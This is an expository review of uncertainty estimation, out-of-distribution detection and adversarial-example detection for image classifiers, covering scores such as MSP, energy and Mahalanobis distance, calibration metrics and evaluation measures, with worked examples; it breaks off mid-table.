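# Predictive uncertainty, out-of-distribution detection and adversarial example detection in neural networks

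## What it means for an input to leave a network's competent region

A neural network classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on examples that people have labeled, and it is usually right on new examples of the same sort. But it has no built-in way to decline, so it returns a class, often with a high probability, even when a photo is too dark to make out, shows something that belongs to none of the listed classes, or has been doctored to cause an error. Researchers have therefore built detectors that run alongside a network and flag the inputs on which nobody should trust its answer.

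This work developed in three fields. Researchers in predictive uncertainty want to know whether the network is unsure of the label. Those in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection want to know whether the input is unlike the training data, and those in adversarial example detection want to know whether someone has tampered with the input.

### From an input to a score

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that tells cats from dogs as its running example. A photo enters this network as a grid of pixel values. Successive layers transform the grid into a list of numbers, called features, which training has shaped to help separate cats from dogs. The last layer combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each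 logit by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog give probabilities of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 0.88, for cat and 0.12 for dog, so the network classifies the photo as a cat.

Softmax has two properties that cause trouble later. Its probabilities always add up to one over the known classes, so a classifier with only cat and dog classes splits the whole probability between them even when the photo shows an airplane. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards any information in their overall size. Logits of 12 and 10 give the first class a probability of 0.88, the same as logits of 2 and 0.

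A detector computes a single number (the score) from some of these quantities and compares it with a cut-off (the threshold). The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability of the top class, which is 0.88 in the example. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) as a baseline for catching both misclassified and OOD inputs. They warned that the number is misleading on its own, because wrong answers can also have high probabilities. MSP is useful for ranking inputs, which is all that thresholding requires. Other scores use the features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features normally vary.

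### The competent region

The competent region of a network is the set of inputs for which we can rely on its predictions. In their 2020 survey, revised in 2021, Julia Lust and Alexandru Condurache call the border of this region the generalization envelope. Each network has its own competent region. If engineers add blurred photos to the training data, blurred cats may move inside it. But an airplane stays outside as long as the only available answers are "cat" and "dog". A correct answer doesn't prove that an input lies inside the region. If a network gets half of all very dark photos right, it got any one of them right by luck.

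A detector cannot identify this region directly, because checking a prediction requires the true label, which is not available at run time. It instead substitutes the set of inputs whose score falls on the acceptable side of a threshold. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) compute an "incompetence score" for each input and explicitly define the region as all inputs that score at or below a threshold, which they set so that 95% of familiar data falls inside. They call a score admissible if accuracy on mildly shifted data falls steadily as the threshold rises and the region includes less familiar inputs.

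In one illustration from Müller and colleagues, a network trained on art, photos and sketches had to classify cartoons. It correctly classified all nine of the cartoons shown with the lowest incompetence scores, but only two of the nine with the highest. This is a small sample, but across all 32 tasks higher scores also went with lower accuracy. In some domains, however, the user had to reject too many inputs for the accuracy gained. The region that the score marks as competent therefore overlaps with the network's real competent region by an amount that varies from case to case.

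### Three ways to leave it

Lust and Condurache sorted the literature by why an input falls outside the competent region. They say research on predictive uncertainty concentrates on inputs near a decision boundary, the surface in feature space where the network's predicted class changes. A puppy photographed from behind might fall there. OOD detection concentrates on inputs far from the training data. These inputs can also be far from any decision boundary, in which case the network's confidence is high and a method that checks only for low confidence misses them. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the network err. Lust and Condurache put them in a separate category because they are often neither near a boundary nor far from ordinary data.

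Lust and Condurache saw all three problems as failures of a network to generalize, and they noted that the same few families of methods appear across the fields. But they could not find a common way of testing those methods. Uncertainty researchers compared predicted probabilities with the true labels of test data. OOD researchers trained a network on one image collection and then mixed in images from another, such as photos of house numbers. Researchers on adversarial examples mixed clean test images with attacked ones. Of the 34 methods in the survey's comparison, only one, a detector by Lee and colleagues that uses the Mahalanobis distance, came with tests on both OOD and adversarial inputs, so Lust and Condurache declined to say which method was best at the combined task.

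The separation has continued since their survey. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a review of work on the overlap between OOD and adversarial inputs, found that the vast majority of researchers still dealt with one or the other. Exceptions include *GIT* (2023), which presents a detector for uncertain, OOD and adversarial inputs together, and *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which covers misclassified, OOD and attacked inputs.

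### Covariate shift and new-class shift

An input can be "unlike the training data" in two different ways, and much confusion in the literature comes from conflating them. Under covariate shift, the input looks different but its correct label is still one of the known classes, as with a blurred photo of a cat. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) include image corruption, medical images from a different scanner or hospital, satellite images from a different season, and animal breeds that did not occur in training. The cat–dog network may well handle any of these changes.

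Under new-class shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, so the network cannot classify it correctly. Researchers call the shift near OOD when the new class resembles the known ones, as a fox resembles a dog, and far OOD when it does not, as with an airplane. Jaeger and colleagues object to the word "near" because blurred cats and unfamiliar breeds are even nearer, and OOD researchers were not testing their methods on them.

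A network also makes mistakes when the input distribution has not shifted. For example, it may misclassify a puppy photographed from behind, even if the camera and the litter are the same as in the training photos.

Adversarial examples are hard to place in this scheme. In the usual formal definition, an attacker adds a perturbation below a fixed size to an input and succeeds if the network's answer changes. An altered photo of a cat still shows a cat, so Karunanayake and colleagues classify adversarial examples as covariate shift, closer to ordinary data than any change of style or camera, and distinguish them by the attacker's malicious intent. The two types of shift can also combine, as when an attacker alters a photo of an airplane until the detector accepts it as ordinary. The attack then targets the detector rather than the classifier.

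### Measuring a detector

Suppose the cat–dog network classifies five photos. Ranked from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. A perfect confidence score would have ranked the two wrong answers last.

The most common summary of such a ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The ranking contains two groups, the inputs to flag and the inputs to keep. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of one group that passes against the share of the other group that passes. The area under it is the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) count this simpler interpretation among the AUROC's merits in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Random guessing gives a value of 0.5,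 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, two wrong and three right answers make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer in last place is less confident than all three right ones, and the wrong answer in third place is less confident than two of them. Five of the six pairs are therefore in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

OOD detection uses the same formula with different labels. The inputs to flag are OOD, and the inputs to keep are in-distribution, including those the network misclassifies. An AUROC of 0.9 for the same score can therefore measure different abilities in two papers.

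OOD papers often also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where "positive" usually means in-distribution. Liang, Li and Srikant follow this convention in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). They set the detector to accept 95% of in-distribution images, and the false positive rate is the share of OOD images it also accepts. If a threshold that accepts 95 of 100 cat and dog photos also accepts 30 of 100 airplane photos, the rate is 30%. Unlike the AUROC, this rate describes a single threshold at which a user might run the system.

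Neither measure reflects how often the network is wrong overall. A network with many easily spotted mistakes can have a higher AUROC than one with a few mistakes that are hard to spot. Researchers on selective classification, in which a network may decline to answer, instead use the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted inputs (risk) against the share of inputs accepted (coverage). Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, give an example from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes. Their network misclassified about 29% of all the test photos, but about 6% of the half with the highest MSP.

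The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. In the discrete form that *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses, one accepts the most confident input, then the two most confident, and so on, notes the error rate each time, and takes the plain mean. For the five photos:

| Photos accepted | Coverage | Errors among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
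| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 2/5 |

The mean of the last column, the AURC, is about 0.197. Even if the score ranked both errors last, the AURC would be 0.13, because the network gets two of the five photos wrong. Geifman and colleagues propose reporting the excess over this minimum, which here is about 0.067. Jaeger and colleagues compute the AURC differently, joining the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives about 0.157 for the same five photos. The difference nearly disappears on a test set of thousands.

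Traub and colleagues have a more serious complaint, that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. Moving the wrong answer from third place to first in the example raises AURC from 0.197 to 0.497. Their alternative, the AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the size of the whole test set instead of by the number accepted so far, and the same move raises it only from 0.16 to 0.24. Switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the six data sets they examined. A hospital that acts only on the most confident answers might still prefer AURC's heavier penalty.

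### Points of dispute

Researchers disagree about what a detector should flag. Jaeger and colleagues contrast an outlier label, which records whether a test input departs from the training data, with a failure label, which records whether the network got the input wrong. For the cat–dog network, the two labels differ as follows.

| Input and the network's answer | Type of shift | By the outlier label | By the failure label |
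|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy from behind, "cat" | none | keep | flag |
| Blurred cat, "cat" | covariate | flag, if blur counts as a departure | keep |
| Blurred cat, "dog" | covariate | flag, if blur counts as a departure | flag |
| Fox, "dog" | new-class, near | flag | flag |
| Airplane, "cat" | new-class, far | flag | flag |
| Cat with a small adversarial change, "dog" | covariate, deliberate | unclear | flag |

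Jaeger and colleagues argue that most OOD researchers say they want to prevent wrong predictions, and should therefore test how well their methods detect them. Li and colleagues treat whether an input comes from a different distribution as a question that matters in its own right, but they object that the usual scores don't measure this. For example, an airplane may happen to have the features that a network uses to tell cats from dogs, and then the network is confident and the features look normal.

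Researchers also disagree about whether one score is enough. Nobody knows beforehand whether a deployed network's next input will be ordinary, unfamiliar or adversarial, so *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* tests a single score with a single threshold, set using only in-distribution data. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) prefer two scores, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for probable errors, each with its own threshold, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. They count every accepted OOD input as an error. By that measure, adding the OOD score helped notably with far OOD inputs but only marginally with near ones.

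There is also doubt about whether a fixed test set can measure detection at all. For OOD inputs, the result depends on which set is used. When Li and colleagues at New York University selected the directions in feature space that best separated one OOD collection from the training data, detection of other collections got worse. The problem is more serious for adversarial inputs, because an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector, will change the inputs to evade it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a test of this on a score that measures how stable a prediction stays when the image is perturbed slightly. Once the attack also aimed for stability, the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones fell to 0.09, far worse than guessing, because the attacked images had become the more stable ones. However, the attack also fooled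 the classifier less often.

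## How uncertainty research judges an input

Lust and Condurache note that research on predictive uncertainty mostly deals with inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Under this assumption, the cat–dog network receives only cats and dogs, photographed much as they were in the training data, and the problem is to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. The optimal policy is then to reject inputs whose top class has a low probability. But this policy is optimal only if the probabilities are right, and most of the field's methods are designed to make them so.

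### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow proved the underlying theorem in 1970, and Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) restate it in simple terms in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. The theorem concerns a rule that uses the true probability of each class given the input. If the largest of these probabilities is at least a threshold T, the rule accepts the input and predicts that class. Otherwise, it rejects the input. No other rule that rejects the same share of inputs has a lower error rate on the inputs it accepts.

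This is because the top probability is also the chance that the prediction is correct. Suppose some other rule accepts a photo with a top probability of 0.7 and rejects one with a top probability of 0.9. Swapping the two keeps the number of accepted photos the same and lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.2. We can keep swapping until every accepted photo has a top probability at least as high as every rejected one, which makes the rule a threshold on the top probability.

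The losses assigned to mistakes and rejections determine the right threshold. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the expected loss from accepting an input is 1 minus its top probability, so rejecting is better when that exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the top probability must be above 0.8 to accept the input. Top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

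Users often can't say how bad a rejection is compared with an error. A hospital may instead want to accept as many scans as possible while keeping the error rate below 1%, or to get the lowest error rate it can while accepting 90% of scans. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same kind of rule solves all three problems. Only the threshold differs, along with how the rule randomly chooses among inputs that fall exactly on it. They also showed that the rule works for an imperfect classifier if the threshold is applied to the true chance that the classifier's answer is wrong, or to any score that ranks inputs in the same order. A network whose probabilities are all too high can therefore still rank inputs perfectly by their chance of error, but the right threshold can't then be calculated from the relative harm of rejections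 and errors.

Errors that change the order are more harmful. Fumera and colleagues consider two overlapping classes where the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other. A single threshold then wrongly accepts some inputs and wrongly rejects others, and moving it can't fix both problems. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tested this on remote-sensing images of farmland, where it gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they chose the thresholds on the test data, and Chow's rule is the special case in which all the thresholds are equal, so the more flexible rule was very unlikely to do worse.

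Chow's rule also takes for granted that one of the listed classes is correct, which is false for a photo of a fox.

### Measuring whether probabilities are right

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually measure the quality of predicted probabilities in one of three ways.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, averaged over test inputs. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.88 and "dog" 0.12, the negative logarithm is about 0.13 when the photo shows a cat and about 2.1 when it shows a dog. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the expected NLL is lowest only when the network's probabilities equal the true ones.

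The Brier score has the same property. For each input, it sums the squared differences between the network's probabilities and a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The same two photos would score about 0.03 and 1.55. The Brier score for one input can't exceed 2, whereas the NLL has no upper limit, so a single very confident mistake can dominate the NLL of a whole test set.

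The expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of inputs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A network can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if it has learned nothing. Suppose that half of the test photos show cats. A network that ignores the photo, gives both classes a probability of 50% and always answers "cat" is right half the time, so its ECE is 0. A network that examines the photo, always gives its answer a probability of 90% and is right 95% of the time has a higher ECE of 0.05.

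| Network | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the photo | 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Examines the photo | 95% | 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.10 |

The useless network has a better ECE but does worse on every other measure. It also cannot work as a detector, because it gives every photo the same score. Binning adds another problem, because overconfident predictions can cancel out underconfident ones in the same bin. ECE is therefore informative only alongside a measure of accuracy or ranking.

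### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were much more accurate than those of a decade earlier but worse calibrated. A 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for a small network of an older design. Their explanation is that training minimizes NLL, and a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can still lower its training NLL by making its probabilities more extreme. In one of their training runs, the NLL on test images got worse in the later stages while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

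Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. With T = 2, the logits of 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest NLL on labeled examples held out from training. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which fits a matrix of numbers instead of a single T, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out examples.

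*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that a higher temperature always makes a classifier's probabilities more spread out, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class. The paper also describes how temperature scaling can go wrong when the network classifies every held-out example correctly, because the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which turns every prediction into a certainty. This is most likely with a small held-out set, and one safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1.

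Temperature scaling helps detection less than its effect on ECE suggests. With two classes it cannot change the ranking of inputs, because a bigger gap between the logits means a higher top probability at any temperature. With more classes the ranking can change. For example, a photo with logits 4, 3 and −10 has a lower top probability than one with logits 4, 2 and 2 at a temperature of 1 (0.73 against 0.79), but a higher one at a temperature of 4 (0.55 against 0.45). In practice the gain is small. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, temperature scaling greatly improved ECE but was no better than the unmodified network at ranking wrong answers below right ones.

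### Dropout and ensembles

Other methods average the probabilities of several networks, an idea from Bayesian statistics. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, so a prediction should count each one in proportion to its plausibility. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so the popular methods use a handful of sampled settings.

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, gets its samples from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network many times and averaged the results. If five runs give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.6, the final probability is 0.73.

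A deep ensemble, introduced by Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, averages the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points. Training and running it takes several times as much computation as a single network. Because the logarithm is concave, the NLL of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average NLL of the members. If one member gives the true class 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average NLL is 1.20, but the NLL of the combined prediction of 0.5 is 0.69. The best member for a given input may still do better than the ensemble, but usually nobody knows in advance which member that will be.

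These methods don't help much in catching mistakes on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 18 of them there and found that most came within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. In the newer *probly* comparison, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) again found a single plain network highly competitive at rejecting its own errors on ImageNet, though some ensemble-based methods beat it. Ensembles had a much clearer advantage on far OOD images.

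The two studies seem to disagree about evidential networks, which are trained to output a whole distribution over class probabilities in one pass. This is largely because they used different measures. Mucsányi and colleagues found evidential networks considerably better than other methods at separating right from wrong answers, as measured by AUROC, which ignores how many mistakes there are. Hofman and colleagues measured accuracy on the accepted inputs and found them consistently worse than the plain network. Evidential networks make more mistakes to begin with, which lowers their score on this measure. When Mucsányi and colleagues used a measure of that kind, the advantage vanished in their data too.

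### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Averaging several sampled predictions also discards information about how much they disagree. Given a blurry photo of an animal, two members of an ensemble may both assign 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", or one may be nearly sure of "cat" and the other of "dog". The average is about 50/50 in both cases. Researchers call the uncertainty in the first case aleatoric, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and in the second case epistemic, which comes from having seen too little data to determine the right model.

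The standard way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of −p log p over the classes, and for two classes it ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 0.693, when both have half. The split is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + the rest

The average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, because it measures how unsure the members are on their own. The rest is the epistemic part, which equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, or how much one would expect to learn about the label from finding out which member is right. It is zero when all members agree.

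| Member 1 (cat/dog) | Member 2 (cat/dog) | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

More training photos might settle the disagreement in the second row, but they would not help with a photo that is too blurry for anyone to read. Chow's rule treats both rows the same because the top probability is 0.5 in each.

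In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) divide the true expected loss on an input into A, the loss that even the best possible predictor would suffer, and E, the extra loss due to the network's imperfections, which they call regret. The score a detector should use depends on what the user wants to limit. A user who only wants few errors should threshold A + E, as in Chow's rule, while one who only wants to avoid regret should threshold E. If a user sets limits on both errors and regret, the best score is a weighted sum, (1 − λ)A + λE, with λ between 1/2 and 1. For example, a hospital that passes rejected scans to a doctor would naturally care about regret if the doctor can't do anything with a truly ambiguous scan.

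### Confidence far from the training data

The discussion so far concerns inputs that resemble the training data. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, become arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from that data. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative number and leaves a positive number unchanged. This makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant.

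If all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing number, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because there are finitely many regions. From there on the logits grow linearly, and so do the gaps between them, except in special cases such as two classes with identical linear functions. If the gap between "cat" and "dog" is 2, the softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.88. A gap of 6 gives 0.998, and a gap of 20 gives a probability about two billionths below 1. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it divides the gap by a fixed number, and the result still grows without limit.

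The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall with distance. It doesn't prove that the network will be confident about a photo of an airplane, because it applies to infinitely distant inputs and pixel values have a maximum.

Agustinus Kristiadi, Hein and Philipp Hennig responded with a Bayesian method in 2020. They replaced the fixed weights of a two-class ReLU network with a bell-shaped distribution around the trained values and averaged the predictions over it. To see why this helps, suppose there is only one weight, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the gap between the logits is the weight times the distance. Far away, nearly every sampled weight gives a confident prediction, but about 2.3% of the samples are negative and confidently give "dog" instead of "cat". The average probability of "cat" therefore levels off at 0.977. In general,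 the gap and the uncertainty about the gap grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays bounded. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that treating only the last layer this way is enough.

The ceiling depends on how wide the distribution is, and 0.977 would still pass most thresholds. Earlier layers may also map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a training example, and then no last layer, Bayesian or not, can tell them apart. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, studied spectral normalization, a countermeasure that restricts the layers' weights so that distant inputs stay distant in feature space. It made estimates of epistemic uncertainty more accurate for four methods that compute them from a single network's features, but made no difference for ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, which rely on disagreement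 between predictions.

### Calibration under covariate shift

Blurred or noisy photos are a more common problem than inputs infinitely far from the training data. In the classic 2019 study of such shifts, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested networks trained on images, text and advertising data, measuring accuracy and calibration as the inputs drifted further from the training data. Both got worse with every method, and good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling lost much of its advantage, probably because the temperature is fitted to unshifted examples. Deep ensembles performed best overall, even with only five members.

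Later results depend heavily on the data set. Mucsányi and colleagues tested networks on photos with added noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, the networks became worse at separating right from wrong answers as their accuracy fell, much as one would expect from Ovadia and colleagues' results. But on ImageNet the AUROC for this task stayed almost constant even at the highest severity, where accuracy was below 25%. ECE also worsened much less on ImageNet, although the plotted comparison uses only the mildest corruptions. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because ImageNet's training photos are much more varied. If so, some earlier results were pessimistic because they came from small data sets.

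A detector with a stable AUROC will still let through many more mistakes at the same threshold once three quarters of the answers are wrong.

### Whether methods can separate the two kinds of uncertainty

The two parts of the entropy split add up exactly to the total, but they may not measure what their names suggest. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on twelve methods by computing the rank correlation between the parts, which is 1 if both rank the inputs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On ImageNet, the correlation was at least 0.78 for every method, and they concluded that the two parts measure the same thing in practice. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photos are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated that this explained a correlation of at most 0.45.

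Paplhám and colleagues object that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may be highly correlated because the true values are. They used CIFAR-10H, in which about fifty people labeled each of 10,000 photos, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. From these probabilities they computed the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which had a correlation of 0.87. A network that makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous photos will produce such a correlation even if its uncertainty estimates are perfect. This undermines the test, though it doesn't show that the correlations on ImageNet were also genuine.

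Paplhám and colleagues also looked at two other image collections on which total risk and regret clearly differ, so good separate estimates would be valuable. Even with the best possible weights, combining each method's two estimates closed a median of only 4% of the remaining distance to the optimum on one collection and 9% on the other, compared with using the better estimate alone.

Wizgall and colleagues avoided human labels by generating the data themselves. They took the inputs of 13 real data tables and drew the outputs from known random functions with known noise, so they could calculate how uncertain a learner ought to be. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. When epistemic uncertainty is defined as the spread of plausible functions, a method's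 estimates of the two uncertainties were often hardly more correlated with each other than the true values were. For a standard ensemble, the correlation between the estimates was 0.36, which is 0.07 lower than the correlation between the true values. The results are encouraging for the better methods, but the task was to predict a quantity from a table, and it is unclear how far they carry over to image classification.

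In the same experiment, every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked the network's actual excess error. No formula for splitting entropy can fix this. If all members of an ensemble are too simple for the task, they can agree on the same wrong answer, and the epistemic part will be close to zero.

A more promising approach may be to obtain the two estimates from different sources. Mucsányi and colleagues paired the entropy of a plain network with the Mahalanobis distance and found a correlation of only 0.15. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) applies a similar idea within one model, taking epistemic uncertainty from the variance of an ensemble and learning ambiguity separately. The epistemic estimate was higher on wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimate followed disagreement among human annotators,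 but only where the data included such disagreement, and most data sets have only one label per input.

The split may not matter much to someone who only wants to reject mistakes on familiar classes. On CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well they avoided errors and by how well they avoided regret, and the two rankings correlated at 0.96.

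## How out-of-distribution detection judges an input

Chow's rule fails on a photo of a fox. The cat–dog network estimates the probability of "dog" assuming that the photo shows either a cat or a dog. A fox looks far more like a dog than a cat, so even a perfectly accurate estimate might be 99% for "dog", and the answer would still be wrong. Better calibration or more photos of cats and dogs would not change this.

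OOD researchers conclude that a detector has to judge familiarity directly. One equation expresses the argument:

chance that the answer is right = chance that the input is in-distribution × chance that the top class is right if it is

Uncertainty methods estimate the second factor and assume the first is 1. For inputs from unknown classes, the first factor should be close to 0, so the second hardly matters.

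*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a standard benchmark for the field, points out that even the best-known papers lacked a formal definition of OOD data, and proposes one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability falls where the training distribution has practically none. The definition covers inputs and labels together. A photo of a car is OOD for an animal classifier because a car photo labelled "car" has zero probability in the training distribution.

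### One baseline for two tasks

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, in which Hendrycks and Gimpel used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect both kinds of example. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the MSP separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93, and CIFAR-10 photos from photos of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. With CIFAR-100, the values were 0.87 and 0.91. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 0.91, but real digits usually scored higher.

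One of their experiments already showed how detecting mistakes can differ from detecting changed inputs. They added background noise to recordings of speech, which raised a network's error rate in recognizing speech sounds only from 29.7% to 30.4%. The MSP was poor at telling the noisy recordings from the clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 for restaurant noise. An extra module, trained on other kinds of noise, reached 0.95. Missing these recordings does little harm if the goal is to catch mistakes, but detecting that the input has changed requires the module.

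Later researchers treated the two tasks as separate fields, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had already left adversarial examples to a separate paper.

### The energy score

Logits of 2 and 0 and logits of 12 and 10 give the same MSP of 0.88. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall size that softmax discards:

energy = −log(sum of exp(logit) over all classes)

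An input with low energy counts as familiar. The first pair of logits has an energy of −2.13 and the second an energy of −12.13. The logarithm of the MSP equals the top logit plus the energy. Familiar inputs tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel in the MSP. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photo and a photo of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

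On a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score lowered the average false positive rate across six OOD collections from 51% to 33%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the collections.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the input, but it measures familiarity only to the extent that networks happen to produce larger logits on familiar inputs. Training doesn't ensure this, because a classifier's probabilities, and so its training loss, depend only on the differences between logits. In a two-class classifier, adding 5 to both logits for a photo lowers its energy by 5 without changing the loss.

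### Distances between features

Other scores use the features from which the network computes its logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run all training images through the network and compute the average feature list μ of each class. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For a new input with features f, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is

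(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

and the score is the smallest such distance over all classes. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that is 2 units from the class average along the first feature has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1. If it is 2 units away along the second, the squared distance is (2/0.5)² = 16, because familiar images hardly ever vary that much in that direction.

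The score assumes that the features of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might satisfy this assumption, because the assumption leads to a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier doesn't have to have such features, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features they examined failed a statistical test of the assumption. The score can still be useful. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the MSP. It rose to 0.991 when Lee and colleagues also combined distances from several layers and slightly altered each input before scoring it.

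Sun and colleagues proposed a score that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. They rescale every feature list to length 1, store the lists of all training images, and measure the distance from a new input to its k-th nearest stored neighbor, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. Using the 50th neighbor instead of the first prevents one odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. The table gives their false positive rates, in percent, for a network trained on CIFAR-10.

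| Score | House numbers | LSUN scenes | iSUN scenes | Textures | Places | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
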